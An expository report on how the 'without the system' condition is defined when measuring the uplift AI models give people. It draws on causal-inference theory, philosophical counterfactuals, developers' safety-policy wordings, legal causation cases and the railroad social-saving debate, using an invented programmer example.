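# Defining "without the system": the baseline problem in comparisons of AI capability

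## What a with-and-without comparison measures

A with-and-without comparison measures the difference between what people achieve with a given AI system and what they would achieve without it. Researchers call this difference uplift and mostly measure it with a randomized trial, in which they randomly choose which participants may use the system, give everyone the same task and compare the scores. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) notes that not every such trial finds that people do better with AI.

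The "with" condition is easy to set up, since someone only has to work using the system. The "without" condition is harder because a person who lacks one AI system may still have another, search a web that AI users have partly written, or rely on methods that an AI system discovered. How well she does "without the system" depends on how much of this she also loses.

Organizations define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute applies the term to bad actors attempting harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, means the change from one model version to the next. In this report, uplift means the difference in performance that access to a system makes compared with a stated alternative, and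 most of the difficulty is in stating that alternative.

### Two results, of which only one happens

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe the problem. For any task, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the system and Y(0) without it. The effect of the system on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced the notation in 1923, and Donald Rubin built a general account of causal inference on it starting in the 1970s.

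Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a system. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. She cannot also spend that year on the standard program, so no one can ever know what the new one did for her.

Testing the same person without the system and then with it does not by itself show what the system caused. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a man who has a headache, takes an aspirin and feels better. It treats the man before the pill and the man after it as two separate units, each with its own pair of potential outcomes. Only two of those four outcomes are observed, and the headache might have gone away anyway. Similarly, a programmer who misses a target on Monday without an AI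 model and hits it on Tuesday with one might have hit it on Tuesday without the model. Holland allows such comparisons for things like light switches, where it is plausible that the response stays constant over time and that the first trial does not affect the second. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for people, because they learn from a first attempt.

The usual solution is to estimate an average effect instead of each individual's. If the system is assigned at random, the average score of those who have it is an unbiased estimate of the average Y(1) for everyone, and the average score of the rest is an unbiased estimate of the average Y(0). Without random assignment, the difference between the two groups can be misleading. *A First Course in Causal Inference* simulates 500 patients and a treatment that lowers their outcome by about 0.5 on average. If a doctor knew whom the treatment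 would help and gave it only to them, the treated patients would do better than the others by 2.17. Assigning the treatment by coin toss would give a difference of −0.55, close to the true effect. A comparison of programmers who decide for themselves whether to use an AI model probably falls somewhere between these two cases, since people tend to adopt tools that suit them.

Randomization deals with the missing result, but it doesn't define Y(0), the result without the system. Holland insists that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", and in his notation the control is a second treatment with its own letter. The distinction between a second treatment and no treatment rarely causes trouble in a drug trial, because a sugar pill is a decent stand-in for nothing. An AI model has no such stand-in, and people who cannot use it do the task some other way.

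### The running example

The result can be written as a function, Y(system, other tools, background knowledge). Other tools include search engines, code editors and rival AI models. Background knowledge is whatever the person knows or can look up. "Without X" changes the first argument from the system X to nothing, but it doesn't specify the other two, and Y is undefined until someone specifies them.

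The following case and its numbers are invented. A programmer has one day to make a piece of software meet a speed target. X is an AI model. Another company sells a rival model, which adds nothing for someone who already has X. Some time ago, X produced a new method of speeding up this kind of code, and its users described the method on the web.

| What the programmer has | Chance of meeting the target | Uplift of X against this alternative |
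|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | |
| The rival model only | 55% | 5 points |
| No AI model, but today's web, including the method X discovered | 40% | 20 points |
| No AI model, and today's web minus that method | 25% | 35 points |
| The tools and knowledge of 2021 | 20% | 40 points |

The programmer lacks X in each of the last four rows, so any of them can serve as the "without" condition. The uplift of X is therefore 5, 20, 35 or 40 points. More data would not narrow that range, because each figure measures uplift against a different baseline.

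The first five-point drop between the rows is X's edge over its rival. The drop from 55% to 40% is what the rival adds to the web, and the drop from 40% to 25% is what the discovered method adds for someone working without AI. The last five points cover everything else that has changed since 2021, some of which may have had nothing to do with X. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal. The method might add less than 15 points for a programmer who still had the rival model, if that model could work out something similar by itself.

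Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. In this example the ratio ranges from about 1.1 to 3, and it is even more sensitive to the choice of alternative than the difference is. If the unaided person has no chance of success, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the sign of a new capability that needs the highest level of scrutiny. If the programmer of 2021 had stood no chance, X would count as the source of an entirely new ability when compared with that programmer, but as 9% better when compared with what was already on sale. The paper's "human alone" condition lets participants use web search and documentation, which corresponds to the 40% row.

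### Three meanings of "without X"

"Without the system" can mean that X is missing for this person today. A trial creates this situation for its control group. Everyone else keeps using X and publishing on the web, and the programmer can still use any other tools the rules allow. If the rules allow the rival model, her chance of success is 55% and the uplift is 5 points. If they forbid all AI models, her chance is 40% and the uplift is 20 points.

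"Without X" can also mean that X is unavailable to everyone from today, for example because its developer withdraws it or a government orders it off the market. At first this makes no difference to a one-day task. The rival is still on sale and the method is still on the web, so the programmer's chance is again 55%. Over the following months the two situations begin to differ, because no further discoveries come from X, its former users move to the rival, and the rival's developer, with one fewer competitor, may put more or less effort into the next version.

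"Without X" can also mean that nobody ever built X. In that case the method is not on the web, unless someone else found it, and the lower rows of the table become relevant, though it is less obvious which one applies. The 25% figure is for a programmer with neither the method nor any AI model, so it fits a history in which nobody built X or its rival and nobody else found the method. If only X had never existed, the rival presumably would have. The rival might have been weaker, if its makers learned from X, or it might have discovered the method itself. The table has no row for a programmer with the rival but without the method, and filling one in would require speculating about how history would have gone without X.

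### Where the imagined world departs from ours

Philosophers call claims about what would have happened counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example "If colonial powers hadn't invaded, the Americas would be very different." Such claims are vague in the same way as "without" in the programmer's case. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, recalls an old puzzle about whether Julius Caesar, in command in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Lewis wrote that "it is right to say either, though not to say both together". Caesar uses the bomb if we hold the arsenal of the 1950s fixed, and catapults if we hold his own knowledge fixed. Similarly, what a programmer would do without X depends on whether we assume they would have today's rival model or the tools of 2021.

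Lewis describes a method for ordinary cases. It starts with a supposition about a particular time and keeps the actual past exactly as it was until shortly before then. It allows a brief transition so that the change isn't abrupt, since a match lying a foot from the striking surface needs a moment to get there. It changes no more than the supposition requires, and events then unfold under the actual laws of nature. The imagined world therefore includes everything that happened before it diverged from the actual one, but anything later only if it comes about afresh there.

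The date when the imagined world diverges from ours determines what the programmer has to work with. X discovered its method between its training and today. If the imagined world diverges this morning, the method is already on the web and stays there. If it diverges before anyone trained X, the method is available only if somebody else finds it. The world where one person loses X and the world where everyone loses it both diverge today, but differ in how many people are affected. The world where X was never built diverges years earlier.

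The recipe also keeps the programmer's past as it was and changes only whether she has the AI model today. This rules out arguing that if she has no model, perhaps her employer bans them, in which case she has kept in practice and would do better than 40%. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument because it revises the past to account for a change in the present, and it is a mistake on what he takes to be the standard reading of counterfactuals. A randomized trial does physically much the same as the recipe, because a coin toss unrelated to her history decides whether she has the model.

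The 25% row describes today's web minus one method, and no date of departure from actual history produces that world. A history that departs from ours today still contains the method. One that departs before X may lack it, but it also lacks everything else that X led to, so the rest of its web is different too. Lewis imagines that Richard Nixon pressed the nuclear button, and asks what it would take for the world to carry on exactly as if he had not. A small miracle could stop the signal in the wire, but Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button, the click would be on tape, he would remember doing it, and light carrying the image of his finger would be on its way into space. Removing every trace would take a "big miracle", made up of many small ones of different kinds, and Lewis gives first priority to avoiding big miracles when he judges which imagined worlds are closest to ours.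 A discovery leaves traces in much the same way, in write-ups, in code that uses it, in later tools and in people's memories. An experimenter may have good reasons to remove as many of them as possible, but the result is still an artificial condition and should not be presented as a description of how things would have gone.

Lewis did not think the recipe covered every case. It needs a supposition about a particular time, and "if kangaroos had no tails" is not about any time. "Without AI" is more like the kangaroo example than the Nixon one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* mention Alan Hájek's suggestion that context might supply the reference time, which is plausible for conversation. Trials and safety policies often lack that much context, so someone has to specify the date.

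Lewis wanted to explain why we hold the past fixed and let the future vary, and to derive this habit from a general standard of similarity between worlds. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (online 2022), Elga replies that the derivation fails in many ordinary cases because of how thermodynamically irreversible processes behave. If Elga is right, Lewis has not explained the habit, but this matters little here because a with-and-without comparison can rely on the habit without explaining it.

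### When other people's use of X changes the result

Using the notation Y(1) and Y(0) means assuming that a person's result depends on whether she has the system, but not on whether anyone else does. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives two everyday examples where it fails. I am less likely to catch flu when my friends get the vaccine, and more likely to buy a product when my friends see an advertisement for it.

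The assumption fails when what users make or publish with an AI system reaches the control group. If people with X put its method on the web and a programmer in the control group reads about it, her chance rises from 25% to 40%. A colleague who has X might also write a script that finds slow code and leave it in a shared folder, where the control group can use it. In both cases, other people's access to X raises the control group's scores, even though nobody in the group has cheated.

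A person's result can depend on who else has the system, and *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) models results this way. There is then more than one effect to measure. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) distinguishes the average direct effect, which comes from changing one person's treatment while everyone else's stays the same, from the global total effect, which compares treating everyone with treating no one. The direct effect can change with the number of other people treated.

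Both appear in the running example if the treatment is access to AI models in general, and if nobody would have found the method without them. A trial run today, with all AI models off limits to the control group, measures 60 − 40 = 20 points. Comparing everybody having AI with nobody ever having had it gives 60 − 25 = 35 points. The trial misses the other 15 points because the control group also received that benefit, and adding participants would not change this. The more widely a discovery spreads, the smaller the trial's figure becomes. If X's useful knowledge were all published, and anyone could apply it unaided, a trial might find no uplift from X even if it had transformed the field.

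Rubin combined no interference with a second requirement, that the treatment have no hidden versions, and called the two together the stable unit treatment value assumption. The textbook's example of a violation is the effect of body mass index on lifespan. People can lower their index through diet, exercise or surgery, which have quite different consequences, so the textbook treats the intervention as ill-defined until the method is specified. "Not having X" has the same defect, since its versions give 55%, 40%, 25% and 20%. This defect is at least easy to fix, because the researcher only has to say which version she means.

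### Control conditions, baselines and the people who need them

Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed researchers running these trials, distinguish a control condition, which is what the comparison group in one particular study may use, from a baseline, which is the reference point against which people report uplift or risk across studies or over time. The two can be the same, but need not be. A trial of X might give its control group today's web and no AI model, and find an uplift of 20 points. Its sponsor might then report an uplift of 40 points against a 2021 baseline. That is legitimate if the sponsor states both the control condition and the baseline, but the extra 20 points come from a separate estimate of how a programmer in 2021 would have done, not from the trial.

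Developers of AI models need such numbers because their safety policies refer to them. In the policy wordings that Vaccaro and colleagues collect, OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making biological threats, Anthropic to models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, and Google to assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many such thresholds do not specify whether the humans in the comparison already have AI. Suppose a developer promised extra safeguards for any model with an uplift of 10 points or more. X would fall below that threshold if the comparison allowed the rival model, and above it on every other row. Whether a company should count only the risk it adds to what rivals already offer is a disputed policy question that no trial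 can settle.

Regulators face the same problem. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. If one company reports that its model adds 5 points and another reports that its model adds 35, an official cannot tell which model is more dangerous, or whether they differ at all, without knowing what each comparison group had access to.

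Forecasters often use a baseline without a control group. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked forecasters how likely it is that some two-year period before 2029 will bring as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. (Effective compute measures the progress between two models by how much more computing power the same gain would have taken without better algorithms.) The baseline is the pace of a past period, so forecasters don't have to imagine a world without AI. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* does require this. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" is how much faster algorithmic progress is with AI than with humans only, and its forecasters estimate how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next. The natural reading is that those humans lose their AI systems at the earlier milestone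 but keep everything the systems had discovered by then.

Economists face the hardest version of this problem. US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) considers whether AI is the reason and answers "perhaps". The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration alone. Growth sped up while AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and while people were changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate as the pandemic eased. He would need to compare the actual US economy with one in which nobody built these systems. No control group can stand in for that economy, because even firms that don't use AI buy from, sell to and learn from firms that do.

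## Which other tools the person is left with

In the running example, X is worth 5 points to a programmer who can switch to the rival model and 20 to one who cannot. The difference comes from the permitted substitutes, the other tools or sources that do some or all of what X did.

Researchers who run trials allow their control groups very different tools. Paskov and colleagues describe some control groups limited to basic internet search and others that can consult human experts or use alternative software. One researcher they interviewed pointed out that programmers had editors with automatic completion before GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and that some of what a control group uses "used to be called AI". A "no AI" rule can therefore permit different tools in different years, even if nobody rewrites it.

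A tool on the market may still not be a substitute for a particular person, who may be unable to afford it or not know how to run it. For harmful tasks, a model that reliably refuses to help with a weapon is also no replacement for one that helps. The programmer with a speed target doesn't face this problem because models have no reason to refuse her request, but someone planning an attack might. In that case, a comparison that counts every model on the market as available would understate what the one helpful model adds.

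### Five wordings

Amazon sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools", and gives internet search as its example of an existing tool. It uses the same comparison for cyberattacks. On an ordinary reading, a rival model that anyone can subscribe to is a publicly available tool, which would make the uplift of X 5 points. An evaluator who followed Amazon's example and gave the control group a search engine would get 20. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research organization GovAI, says only that Amazon's tools "might include other models". Amazon's account of how it measures uplift doesn't settle whether they do. In one place it compares people who have the model with people who don't, and in another it compares them with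 people using "other existing resources", again with internet search as an example.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more explicit. Its risk assessment considers what a model adds to currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. If the rival in the running example is open-weight, the baseline includes it and X adds 5 points. If the rival's developer keeps the weights private and sells access, "currently available tools" probably still covers it, though a reader could argue that Microsoft would not have singled out open-weight models if it had meant all models.

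Open-weight models are worth singling out because they are the substitute an attacker is most likely to keep. A developer can withdraw a closed model or train it to refuse, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can train the refusals out of it. The comparison is only one input to Microsoft's decision, however. Microsoft defines its thresholds by "meaningful uplift" to an expert or a medium-skilled actor, without specifying the alternative.

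Meta has since changed its test, but under the framework it published in February 2025 (Meta, 2025), a model reached the critical threshold, at which development stops, if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of threat scenarios and Meta could not mitigate the risk. This condition is hard to meet. The programmer has some chance of meeting her target on every row of the table, so X does not uniquely enable her to do it. Even if she had no chance with the web alone, X would not meet the condition if the rival could also help her, and the rival would not meet it because X could. If two companies each released a model that made an attack possible for the first time, neither model would be the unique enabler. The 2025 framework also had a lower threshold, at which Meta would withhold release, for models that gave "significant uplift" without enabling a whole scenario.

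Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026. The usual question in the new framework is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and "uniquely enable" remains in only one part of the critical threshold. A model can contribute substantially even when another model would have done the same. Meta also changed the criterion for which catastrophes the framework covers. A catastrophe used to qualify if nobody could bring it about with "existing tools and resources". The new text adds "but without access to general-purpose AI", which excludes both X and its rival from the tools the person is left with. Under the new wording, the programmer keeps today's web, including the method that X discovered, and the uplift is 20 points.

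The cyberattack scenarios changed in a similar way. In 2025 Meta compared the cost of some AI-enabled attacks with the price of services on the black market, so the substitute for AI was a hired criminal. The new scenarios depend on whether AI makes an attack much cheaper or faster than is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". For the programmer, the 2025 comparison would be with a freelance specialist's daily rate. The new one may let her keep an older, weaker AI model, since only the most advanced models count as "frontier". The table has no row for that case, but her chance would presumably be between 40% and 55%.

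California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that a model outputs if the public can get that information "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". The law defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on a broad data set. A developer can therefore excuse its model by pointing to a website or textbook with similar information, but not by pointing out that a rival's foundation model would have given the same answer.

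If X tells the programmer about the method it once discovered, the exclusion applies, because the method is now on the web. The exclusion doesn't cover further help from X, such as finding the slow parts of her code and adapting the method to them. The nearest row is again the 40% one, and the uplift is 20 points. If an AI model writes a page and someone posts it, the law's definitions don't settle whether the source is the website or the model. This ambiguity will affect more and more information as AI-written pages accumulate.

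| Wording | Rival model | Today's web | Uplift of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: publicly available research or tools | Unclear | Kept | 5 or 20 points |
| Microsoft: available tools, including open-weight models | Kept if open-weight, probably kept otherwise | Kept | 5 points |
| Meta, 2025: "uniquely enable" | Kept | Kept | Not a matter of points; X fails the test |
| Meta, 2026: existing tools without general-purpose AI | Removed | Kept | 20 points |
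| California: sources other than a foundation model | Removed | Kept | 20 points |

None of the five uses as its baseline the web as it would be if X had never discovered anything, so the 25% row does not apply here. Some thresholds in the same documents involve no comparison with a "without" case, so a rival's progress cannot move a model below them. For example, Amazon's threshold for automated AI research is a model capable of "replacing human researchers", and Microsoft states its thresholds for autonomy in hours or days of human work.

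Vaccaro and colleagues define the baseline as "open-source documents, search engines, and commodity software already available". That definition seemed to exclude AI models when they were rare. More than a billion people now use AI, and it is hard to say why a chatbot is not commodity software.

A sensible way to choose between the lists is to ask which tools the decision would take away. A developer deciding whether to release X can withhold only X, so the programmer keeps the rival and the relevant difference is 5 points. A legislature deciding whether to regulate all such models could take away both, so the relevant difference is 20 points. On this view, Microsoft's wording suits a single company's release decision and California's suits a law, while Meta's new wording holds a company to the standard one would expect of a regulator.

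A company's case for leaving rivals off the list is partly practical. Keeping them on means measuring them, which Williams and colleagues argue is harder than it sounds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the threshold that required them. For another company's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. If X's developer accepts a rival's advertised score of 55% when the true figure is 45%, it will report an uplift of 5 points instead of 15. Open-weight models are easier to measure because anyone can download and test them.

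### When either model would have done

The other reason for caution about counting rivals is that the losses from removing each model separately may not add up to the loss from removing both. For example, a person might succeed 60% of the time with both models, 55% without X, 60% without the rival, and 40% without either. Removing both lowers her success rate by 20 points, but removing them one at a time shows only the 5 points lost without X. The other 15 points come from having at least one of the two models.

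Philosophers call a result overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. The usual example is a man shot by two marksmen at once, where either bullet alone would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so if we ask whether each marksman's shot made the difference, neither seems to have killed him. The programmer's case is a partial version of this, because X does a little more than the rival.

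If each developer measures its own model against a market that includes the other's, both can truthfully report a small uplift, or none, even though the two models together raise the person's chance of success by half. This matters little for a speed target, but if the task were an attack, a regulator who added up the developers' reports would conclude that AI had contributed almost nothing. Some companies go further and reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a competitor does, as discussed later under safety policies.

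One way to divide the 20 points is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. It imagines adding the contributors one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. Starting from 40% with no AI model, there are two orders:

- If X comes first, it adds 20 points, and the rival then adds nothing.
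- If the rival comes first, it adds 15 points, and X then adds 5.

X's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 5, or 12.5 points. The rival's is the average of 0 and 15, or 7.5, and the two add up to 20. Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

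The two orders can represent two possible histories of product releases. A company that tests its model against whatever is currently available in effect uses only the order that happened. If the rival came out first, it scored 15 points and X later scored 5. If X had come out first, it would have scored 20 and the rival nothing. With a threshold at 10 points, whichever model came first would need extra safeguards and the second would not, even though the second might be better. The Shapley value does not depend on which model came out first.

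The 12.5-point figure is a way to divide credit or blame for a joint result among those who produced it. That could be useful to someone dividing the cost of a safety program between developers. It isn't a prediction, because no possible event changes the programmer's chance by 12.5 points. Her chance falls by 5 points if X disappears and by 20 if both models disappear.

X's Shapley value also depends on how many rival models are included. Suppose a third company releases an exact copy of the rival. The programmer's chance with any combination of models is unchanged, and losing X alone still lowers it by 5 points. But X now comes first in only a third of the possible orders. It adds 20 points in those and 5 in the rest, so its Shapley value falls to 10. In general, with n identical rivals, X's value is 5 + 15/(n + 1) points, which is 6 when there are fourteen. This dependence on the number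 of rivals is reasonable if the purpose is to share out responsibility, but it would be odd in a property of X itself.

All of this assumes that the rival adds nothing for someone who already has X. Williams and colleagues cite research by Jones and others (2024) on how people can combine models to do more harm than any single model would allow. If the two models together gave the programmer a 70% chance, losing X would lower it by 15 percentage points and losing the rival would lower it by 10. The two would then be partly complements, and a comparison that treated them only as substitutes would miss part of what each contributes.

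### How courts handle several sufficient causes

Courts have met the same problem in asbestos cases. To prove causation in negligence, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which is a with-and-without comparison. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, can appear decades after exposure, and many patients inhaled the fibers while working for several employers in turn. Doctors usually can't tell whose fibers started the disease, so a patient suing any one employer can't show that he would have stayed healthy but for that employer's conduct. Under the ordinary test he loses against every employer, even if all of them were negligent.

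In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set the test aside for such cases and held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the same court held that each employer should pay only in proportion to its share of the risk, an approach similar to the Shapley value. Within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma, making each responsible employer liable for the full damages, with a right to recover contributions from the others.

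In the British cases, one employer's fibers may have done all the damage, but nobody knows which employer's. The programmer's case has no such uncertainty, because the table gives the result for every combination. *Ford Motor Company v Boomer* (2013), a case against manufacturers, is a closer match. The Supreme Court of Virginia asked whether exposure to a company's product would have been enough to cause the disease without the other exposures. Applied to the two models, this test compares each with no AI at all and gives 20 points for X and 15 for the rival, whereas the but-for test gives 5 and 0.

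Courts made these exceptions because they use causation to decide who pays an injured person, and a rule that lets several wrongdoers all escape by blaming one another defeats that purpose. Meta made a similar change when it moved from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute", and Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or very large losses. Such language is better suited to assigning responsibility for harm than to forecasting. Someone who wants to know how much safer the world would be if one company held back its model still needs the but-for answer, even if it is close to zero.

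### The United States in 1890 without railroads

So far we have assumed that the substitutes stay as they are, but without X the rival might have developed differently. Nobody can run a trial to test this, but economic historians have made the same kind of comparison for sixty years, and their work is the fullest attempt on record.

Many historians used to regard railroads as indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century. Robert Fogel tested this in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) by asking what the United States would have lost in 1890 without them. He calculated the "social saving", the difference between the actual cost of moving farm products in 1890 and the cost of moving them between the same places by the next best means, boats and wagons.

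Fogel began with wheat, corn, beef and pork shipped from the Midwest to the East and South. Water freight rates were lower than rail rates, so his first result was that railroads had made this trade about $38 million a year more expensive. He then added costs that the rates left out. Boats lost more cargo, goods had to change vessels, wagons had to cover the distance from the water, and taxpayers had paid for part of the canals. The largest addition, about $48 million, was for slow journeys and frozen waterways, which he priced as the cost of keeping larger stocks in the East. With these additions, he calculated that railroads saved $73 million, or about 0.6% of gross national product (GNP).

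The shorter trips from farms to local markets mattered more, because the alternative was a horse and wagon. Fogel assumed that land more than about 40 miles from a navigable waterway would have dropped out of commercial farming, and he estimated the loss from land values. These trips accounted for about $248 million, which brought the total to about $321 million, or 2.7% of GNP.

A country without railroads would have had strong reasons to improve its other transport, so Fogel next drew up a plan for 37 additional canals, totaling about 5,000 miles, on routes where the terrain and water supply would have allowed them. All but about 7% of farmland would then have been within 40 miles of a waterway. With these canals and some better roads, his estimate of the railroads' contribution fell by a third, to about $214 million, or 1.8% of GNP. Fogel also suggested that motor vehicles might have arrived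 sooner, but he did not estimate the effect. He concluded that no single innovation had been vital to economic growth in the nineteenth century.

Critics objected that Fogel took his water rates from the real 1890, when railroads carried much of the freight. If boats had had to carry everything, canals and harbors might have become congested, raising rates. Fogel defended his assumption in 1979, arguing that waterways could have handled the traffic at roughly constant cost. The programmer's table relies on a similar assumption, since the rival's 55% was measured while X was serving part of the market. If X vanished and all its users moved to the rival, the rival might become slower or more expensive.

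In 1969 the economist Paul David pressed another objection, that Fogel kept the rest of the economy as it was. Railroads affected where cities grew and how large factories became, and large factories can be cheaper to run. Fogel calculated the cost of moving the actual shipments of 1890 by other means, so he left out anything that happened because transport was cheap. He thought that using the actual shipments made his figure too high, since people without railroads would have shipped less and chosen nearer markets. That argument is sound if the rest of the economy worked efficiently and had no important economies of scale, and much of the dispute is about whether this was true. His main estimate also covered only farm products, not passengers, coal or manufactured goods.

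Donaldson and Hornbeck returned to the question in 2016 with a digital map of the transport network. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used these routes to measure each county's "market access", which is higher when a county can trade cheaply with many large markets. Comparing counties as the network grew between 1870 and 1890, they found that a 1% increase in market access raised the value of farmland by about 0.5%. They then removed the railroads from the map and estimated that farmland would lose about 60% of its value, a yearly loss of about 3.2% of GNP.

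That is not far above Fogel's 2.7%. The larger disagreement is about the canals, which Donaldson and Hornbeck calculate would have made up for only about 13% of the loss. Fogel's method mainly measures whether a farm is near a waterway, and he laid out his canals to put farms near waterways. Market access also depends on where the waterway leads. A canal may pass close to a farm but offer a roundabout route to most of the places where the farmer could sell, while a dense rail network connects nearly all places to one another. A substitute can look adequate on the one journey an analyst examines and still be poor across all the journeys people make. Similarly, an AI model that nearly matches X on one benchmark might be a poor substitute across all the tasks people use X for.

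Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), extended the approach to manufacturing and found a much larger effect. They estimate that without railroads, aggregate productivity in the United States in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower. Most of the difference comes from an assumption about efficiency. In a textbook economy, firms expand until another dollar of labor and materials produces exactly one dollar of output, so if cheaper transport leads a factory to expand a little further, the only gain is the saving on freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that American manufacturers stopped well short of that point, as firms do when they keep their prices high or can't borrow enough. If another dollar of inputs would have produced, say, $1.30 of output, each dollar of expansion caused by the railroads was worth 30 cents on top of the saved freight.

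The estimates range from under 2% to about a quarter, though they are not all percentages of the same thing. For his lowest figure, Fogel allowed canals and roads to improve, counted only farm products and assumed that everything else ran efficiently. The highest estimate includes factories and does not assume efficiency. Modellers must also decide whether people would stay in a poorer country, leave it or never come, which makes a large difference to total output in a nation of immigrants. Better archives would help with some of these problems, but researchers would still have to choose what to hold fixed.

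The trials of AI models resemble Fogel's calculation more than the later calculations. Both groups get the same task, just as Fogel's boats carried the same wheat to the same cities, and the uplift is how much worse or more slowly the group without the model does it. The programmer with X may also take on projects she would never have attempted without it, and her company may hire more people because those projects are now profitable. A trial with a fixed task doesn't measure these gains. The railroad studies suggest that they can be larger than the gain a trial does measure, although nobody has shown this for AI.

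### A lead of some months

Fogel's comparison stops at 1890. Trucks later took over much of the work that would have been hardest to do without trains, so one effect of the railroads was to provide cheap overland freight several decades before trucks could. With AI models, the equivalent period is much shorter.

Suppose the rival improves, and in four months it gives the programmer the same 60% chance as X. The uplift of X over the rival is 5 points until then and zero afterwards. If 1,000 programmers attempt such a task every month, X accounts for 50 extra successes a month, or 200 in total. If the rival closes the gap steadily over the four months instead of all at once, the total is about 100. Once a rival catches up, the lasting difference X has made at this task is that people could do it a few months earlier. Compared with having no AI model, the uplift of X stays at 20 points indefinitely.

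Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the lag at three months.

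The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result in which the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cyber capabilities score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. If a company measures cyber risk against available open-weight models, as Microsoft's wording suggests it does, the general figure of four months would make the substitutes look closer than they are. With a lag of seven months instead of four, the programmers' 200 additional successes would become 350.

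These figures measure leads that have already ended. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses a different index, found in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, had matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a score of 60. GPT-5.4 had kept its lead over open-weight models for 3.4 months, but nobody could know how long Claude Fable 5 would keep its own until an open-weight model reached 60. Likewise, if X is the best model available, its lead has not ended, and any figure for its length is a forecast based on earlier leads.

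How much a few months' lead is worth depends on the task. For the programmer, meeting a target in June instead of October may be a small convenience. In computer security, the first people to get a model that finds software flaws can repair or exploit them before anyone else has the means, and the rival's catching up later does not undo a data theft. X's developer can also stay ahead by using X to build a better model, which the rival then needs several more months to match, even though each ability is exclusive only briefly. Discoveries made during the lead raise a separate difficulty, since others might have made them anyway.

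The observed lag also comes from a world in which X exists. Its release showed rivals what was possible, and they may have studied its answers or trained their own models on them. Without X, they might have needed a year to reach the level they reached in four months. X's contribution would then be a year's lead, eight months of which were lost because rivals could copy it. Rivals could equally have needed less than four months without X, if it drew away customers and researchers they would otherwise have had. Epoch AI's lags cannot distinguish between these cases, because they record when each model reached a given level and not what its makers learned from the others.

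## When the comparison group uses AI anyway

A trial's rules can forbid the programmer to use AI, but she may use it anyway, sometimes without noticing. Medical researchers rarely have this problem with a new drug because people in the comparison group can't buy it, whereas anyone can open an AI model in a browser. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made this contrast and expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI trials, especially when the comparison group has internet access.

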